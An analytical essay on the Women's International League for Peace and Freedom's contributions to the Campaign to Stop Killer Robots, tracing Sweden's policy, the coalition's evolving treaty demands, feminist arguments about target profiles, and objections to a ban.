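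WILPF Sweden did not treat the government's promise as a success either. In the 2021 booklet, Irsten wrote that Sweden had not yet acted on it and had not joined the 30 countries calling for a ban. Yet in a poll for the campaign, 76 per cent of Swedes opposed the weapons, the highest share among the 28 countries polled. In an article that Olof Klugman posted online, Daan Kayser of PAX complained that Sweden had stayed away when a dozen countries set out the rules they wanted. Irsten's explanation, in FUF's *Killer robots* (2021), was that Sweden listened to allies such as the United States and that countries buying Swedish arms could put pressure on it.

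Sweden's position changed little over the next few years. A later text from Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, criticises the country for mainly promoting a political declaration and a code of conduct, and describes the new Moderate-led government as having been "worryingly quiet". In April 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Sweden Should Oppose Killer Robots* still found no commitment to work for a treaty.

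That September, however, Sweden was one of the 42 states that signed Brazil's joint declaration on moving towards negotiations. This was a real change, but it came more than five years after Linde's speech and under a different government. Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Norway also signed, as did France and Germany. Sweden could therefore support negotiations without breaking with its neighbours or leaving the CCW, its preferred forum. That seems a more likely reason for the change than WILPF's lobbying in 2020, although the government may have had others. Sweden was not among the co-sponsors that Stop Killer Robots listed for the General Assembly's resolution three months later.

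## What WILPF contributed to the campaign's message and demands

The campaign's demands have changed a good deal since 2013. WILPF and other members published their own dated statements over the same years, so readers can check which ideas WILPF voiced before the coalition did and which it took from others.

### The demands in 2013, 2020 and 2026

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave four main reasons for the pre-emptive ban it demanded at its launch in April 2013. The weapons would lack the judgement that the laws of war require, it would be unclear who was responsible for unlawful deaths, rival states might start an arms race, and governments that risked fewer soldiers might go to war more readily. None of these reasons concerned policing, borders, gender or race.

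Five years later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told the GGE that it wanted to retain meaningful human control over the use of force, and that a ban was the way to do it.

In its November 2020 vision statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots rejected autonomous killing in "warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances". It also promised to counter digital dehumanisation and to challenge inequalities that technology reproduces or worsens. It wanted a treaty that would prohibit "machines that determine whom to kill" and require meaningful human control.

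By November 2021 this had become a three-part demand. In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers, the campaign asked governments to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control, prohibit systems designed to target humans, and regulate the rest.

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* still has that structure. The first prohibition would cover a weapon if nobody could limit where or how long it operates, or if it could switch to a new type of target without human approval. The second would cover any autonomous weapon that targets people, "even when used with human control". A ship's anti-missile system could presumably stay legal if its crew kept meaningful control of it.

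In 2025 Stop Killer Robots also widened its work to AI systems that suggest targets or support military decisions. It now describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects personal data without consent. Its main goal is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### WILPF's case for a ban

WILPF's first statements to the CCW made much the same case as the coalition. WILPF (2014) called weapons without meaningful human control legally and ethically unacceptable and asked for a pre-emptive ban. WILPF (2015) added that people, though fallible and violent, can reason morally and that machines probably cannot. Neither statement discussed gender.

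At the April 2016 expert meeting, Ray Acheson delivered a statement for WILPF (2016). It started from the philosopher Simone Weil's view that the means of war matter as well as its ends, because weapons affect how people relate to one another. Acheson argued that armies turn recruits into fighters by breaking down their ethics and building up a violent masculinity that lacks empathy. In Acheson's view, an autonomous weapon would complete that process because it would have no empathy to break down.

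Acheson (2020) developed the argument further in the third edition of *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots*, a version of which had existed since at least March 2019. Much of the guide's feminist case concerns "target profiles", the patterns of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. A profile can be crude. Acheson described small Chinese drones that could carry heat sensors and attack anything with a body temperature. To target only some people, a weapon needs further cues, which might include sex, apparent age, skin colour or clothing.

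Acheson thought prejudice could enter a profile by accident, as when facial recognition performs worse on people of colour, voice recognition performs worse on women's voices, or software wrongly rates a woman of colour as more likely to reoffend than a white woman. Someone could also deliberately program a weapon to kill everyone of a certain ethnicity, religion or sex.

The accidental route is harder to assess because Acheson's examples come from civilian software and the guide gives no sources for them. The examples also describe different kinds of error, and a weapon that must match a face before firing might miss its target or kill the wrong person, depending on how it fails. The deliberate route doesn't depend on faulty software, and better recognition would make such a weapon more dangerous.

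The argument about men of fighting age appeared before the guide, in *Sex and drone strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014), a joint paper by Reaching Critical Will and Article 36. The paper examined the practice of treating adult men as militants when choosing drone targets or counting the dead. A man is a civilian unless something about his role or conduct makes him a lawful target. Treating him as a target because of his sex and age alone takes away his protection as a civilian, which is why the paper called the practice gender-based violence. It also warned that the practice set a precedent for sorting people into blanket categories as weapons became more autonomous.

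According to Acheson's guide, the practice also reinforces the belief that men are naturally violent, makes their lives seem more expendable than women's, and adds to the risks of forced recruitment, arbitrary detention and summary execution that civilian men already face.

The evidence for the practice was weaker in 2014 than the guide suggests. The executive summary of *Sex and Drone Strikes* said that secrecy made targeting standards hard to establish and that there were "some indications" that the United States treated being male as a sign of militancy. The guide turned this into a flat statement that civilian men are "often targeted", or counted as militants, only because they are men of a certain age. Acheson conceded in the next sentence that men are not necessarily targeted only because they are men.

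The same argument applies to policing and borders. A government that can program a weapon to identify a group can use it against that group at home. Acheson expected rich countries to use the weapons against poor ones, and rich people to use them against the poor in their own country. The guide mentions suppressing protests, propping up regimes and controlling borders. It has less on surveillance, only a remark that trans people are watched because of their clothes.

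WILPF opposes all war, yet it campaigns for human control over killing. Acheson argued that handing the decision to a machine is "especially cynically abhorrent", because taking a life requires a person who can be held to account. Acheson also hoped that the fight for human control would make people face the violence they already commit. WILPF prefers a ban to rules on use for a more practical reason. In 2014 it pointed out that the laws of war govern how armies use weapons, while a ban could also stop countries from developing, producing and stockpiling them.

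WILPF still asks for a ban in simpler terms than the campaign does. In May 2025 it called for a treaty prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons, without mentioning regulation for some of them. The difference is partly a matter of definition. WILPF defines autonomous weapons as those without meaningful human control, which the campaign also wants to prohibit, but the campaign uses the term for a wider class. WILPF does go further than the campaign on military AI in general, and in a submission to the UN it called prohibiting all military use of AI "the only responsible path".

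### Who introduced which idea

WILPF's influence on an idea counts as documented if a dated or signed text shows it. It counts as plausible if WILPF made the point before the campaign did and had a way of passing it on. It counts as unsupported if others made the point first or if nothing connects WILPF with the change.

The call for a ban predates WILPF's involvement. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) describes the British group as the first NGO to call for one, in March 2012. ICRAC's founding *Mission Statement* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2009) had already urged governments to discuss prohibiting armed autonomous systems, and Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had called for a ban in an April 2011 article. Article 36 may still have been the first NGO to do so, since ICRAC had only proposed a discussion and Williams wrote as an individual.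 There is documentation that WILPF repeated the demand at the CCW, but no evidence that it originated the demand.

Credit for "meaningful human control" also belongs to Article 36. In March 2013 a British minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, the group replied that this promise was too vague, because a human always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It asked instead for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements:

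- The operator and planners have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects.
- A person takes a positive action to start the attack.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the result.

Others had already written about "human control", including ICRAC's experts in 2010 and the US Defense Department in 2012. But *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the full phrase, "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) finds no single originator of the concept but also traces the term to Article 36's 2013 report.

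WILPF took up the phrase "meaningful human control" by May 2014 and helped to spread it. In *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, published in the newsletter's final issue on that month's expert meeting, Acheson called such control the main point of common ground and suggested it as a basis for prohibition. This documents WILPF's part in promoting the term but not its effect on governments, because Article 36 had also been giving delegates briefing papers on the concept.

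WILPF may have borrowed an argument from Article 36 as well as the phrase. In 2013 Article 36 argued that the law gets its force from people who are free to obey or break it, so better software could not solve the problem. A year later WILPF told the CCW that "what gives law meaning is free will". The two groups worked together on the drone paper that year, so it is at least as plausible that Article 36 influenced WILPF as the reverse.

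Human Rights Watch did most of the visible work of turning the call for a ban into a proposed treaty. According to *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the campaign published the key elements of a treaty in November 2019. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch proposed treaty elements at a seminar in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020 and published them in *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*. In April, Docherty presented the campaign's version to an online forum that the German government organised for 63 countries. WILPF could have commented through the Steering Committee, but a claim that it wrote or shaped these elements would be unsupported.

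WILPF's influence on the proposed ban on weapons that target people is harder to judge. WILPF said in 2016 that an autonomous weapon "reduces people to objects", and the campaign now uses almost the same words to justify this ban, so WILPF plausibly influenced the reasoning. The claim that it influenced the demand itself is unsupported, because Acheson's 2020 guide did not ask for a separate ban on weapons that target people but remain under human control. UNIDIR had already suggested in 2014 that states might allow less autonomy in weapons aimed at people than in those aimed at equipment. When the campaign made "targeting humans" the theme of its global meeting in March 2021, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 moderated the panel. Two of the three speakers came from ICRAC and none from WILPF.

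WILPF's strongest claim to have shaped the campaign's message is on gender. Its 2014 paper with Article 36 and its 2016 statement came four to six years before the campaign's vision statement. The campaign also supported a series of feminist papers on autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* records. Acheson's *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* (2020) was one of them. Outside the coalition, the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy's *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) recommended WILPF's guide. WILPF's early work on gender and the campaign's support for it are documented, and this work plausibly changed the coalition's message. Article 36 deserves some of the credit, since its Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash co-wrote the 2014 paper.

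WILPF's guide discussed biased software before the campaign made its public commitments on race in 2020, so it plausibly had some influence on them. The campaign's own account gives more prominence to other causes. In June 2020 the campaign issued a statement supporting the Black Lives Matter protesters and admitting that civil society had failed to address systemic racism. That October it held a forum with the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International on race and intersectionality, the way different kinds of discrimination combine. It had also set up a Working Group on Intersectionality in May, which advised on the coalition's structures and working practices. The annual report does not list the group's members, who may have included WILPF staff, or mention the group drafting any treaty demand.

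Other organisations raised the use of these weapons in policing before WILPF did. In May 2014 Amnesty International (2014) asked the CCW to support a ban that would cover less-lethal robotic weapons and use outside armed conflict. WILPF's statement to the same meeting, on the same day, did not mention the police. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also published a study of the weapons' human rights implications in 2014. WILPF's briefing that June helped to publicise the issue, but the claim that WILPF brought policing into the campaign's message is unsupported.

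The phrase "digital dehumanisation" appears in the campaign's 2020 vision statement but not in WILPF's January 2020 guide. Acheson did express the idea in the guide, writing that autonomous weapons dehumanise people by turning them into target profiles. It is plausible that the campaign drew on WILPF for the idea, but the claim that WILPF coined the term is unsupported.

### Objections to the ban and the feminist argument

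Three legal scholars put the most direct case against a ban to the CCW in May 2014. They argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons would comply with it better than human soldiers do. Acheson (2014), in *Meaningful deliberation*, replied that neither claim was certain and that both relied largely on assumptions about future technology. This reply is fair, but it weakens as technology improves. WILPF's point about free will would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes, though it will not persuade anyone who judges a weapon only by how many civilians it kills.

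Critics have also attacked meaningful human control, the alternative that campaigners offer. An article on Just Security, a website on law and security, warned that without a definition the term could become just a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". UNIDIR noted that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards, but also that the laws of war already use undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". The campaign's current examples of such control, including limits on where and how long a weapon operates, answer part of the objection.

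*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) goes further and rejects the word "control". It argues that control conflicts with autonomy even among people, because commanders routinely delegate decisions to subordinates, and proposes "meaningful human command" as a better standard. The comparison between machines and subordinates is weakest on responsibility. A subordinate officer can refuse an unlawful order and can be tried for obeying one, but as Acheson wrote in the guide, "We cannot lock up a machine for committing war crimes".

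Supporters of the weapons also answer the feminist case by arguing that robots will not rape. Acheson called this a myth, because a commander could program a machine to commit sexual violence, and states and armed groups already order soldiers to do so. This shows that robots would not end sexual violence as a weapon of war, but it does not address the rapes that soldiers commit without orders, which a force with fewer soldiers might reduce.

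A harder problem is that WILPF's own evidence concerns armed drones, which people operate. If drone crews and analysts treat men as militants, human judgement has not prevented the bias. Acheson would reply that a person can at least doubt the category and hold fire, whereas a machine applies it every time. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but meaningful human control cannot by itself protect these men. The campaign's separate proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people would stop machines from profiling men this way, but it would not remove the prejudice of human crews.

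The guide is least convincing on how communities would react to attacks by autonomous weapons. Acheson objected to the assumption that men are violent, then predicted "a violent masculine response from affected communities" without citing evidence.

However, research on the UN talks offers some support for looking at gender. *A 'Male' Future?* (2018) analysed the language of participants in the CCW debate and found that opponents of a ban applied gender stereotypes to the weapons and gave states willing to use them the role of male protector.

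### What reached the draft treaty text

States had taken up only part of the campaign's message by the GGE's last year. In March 2025 the campaign complained that the rolling text did not reflect ethical and human rights considerations or the campaign's proposed ban on systems that target people.

Stop Killer Robots was more positive about the draft's treatment of human control in its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*. It said the draft contained elements that negotiators could use for "cornerstone rules" on human control. But states had still not addressed weapons that target people, and the campaign feared that the growing focus on compliance with existing law would downplay the broader importance of human control. It advised governments to protect the draft from cuts, start negotiations, and use them to address the missing prohibition on weapons that target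 people.

The campaign published this assessment before the GGE's final session, so it describes the draft that delegates brought to the session but does not show what they kept in September. In the briefing, the campaign called weapons that target people a "critical ethical and legal issue", but did not mention gender, race or algorithmic bias.
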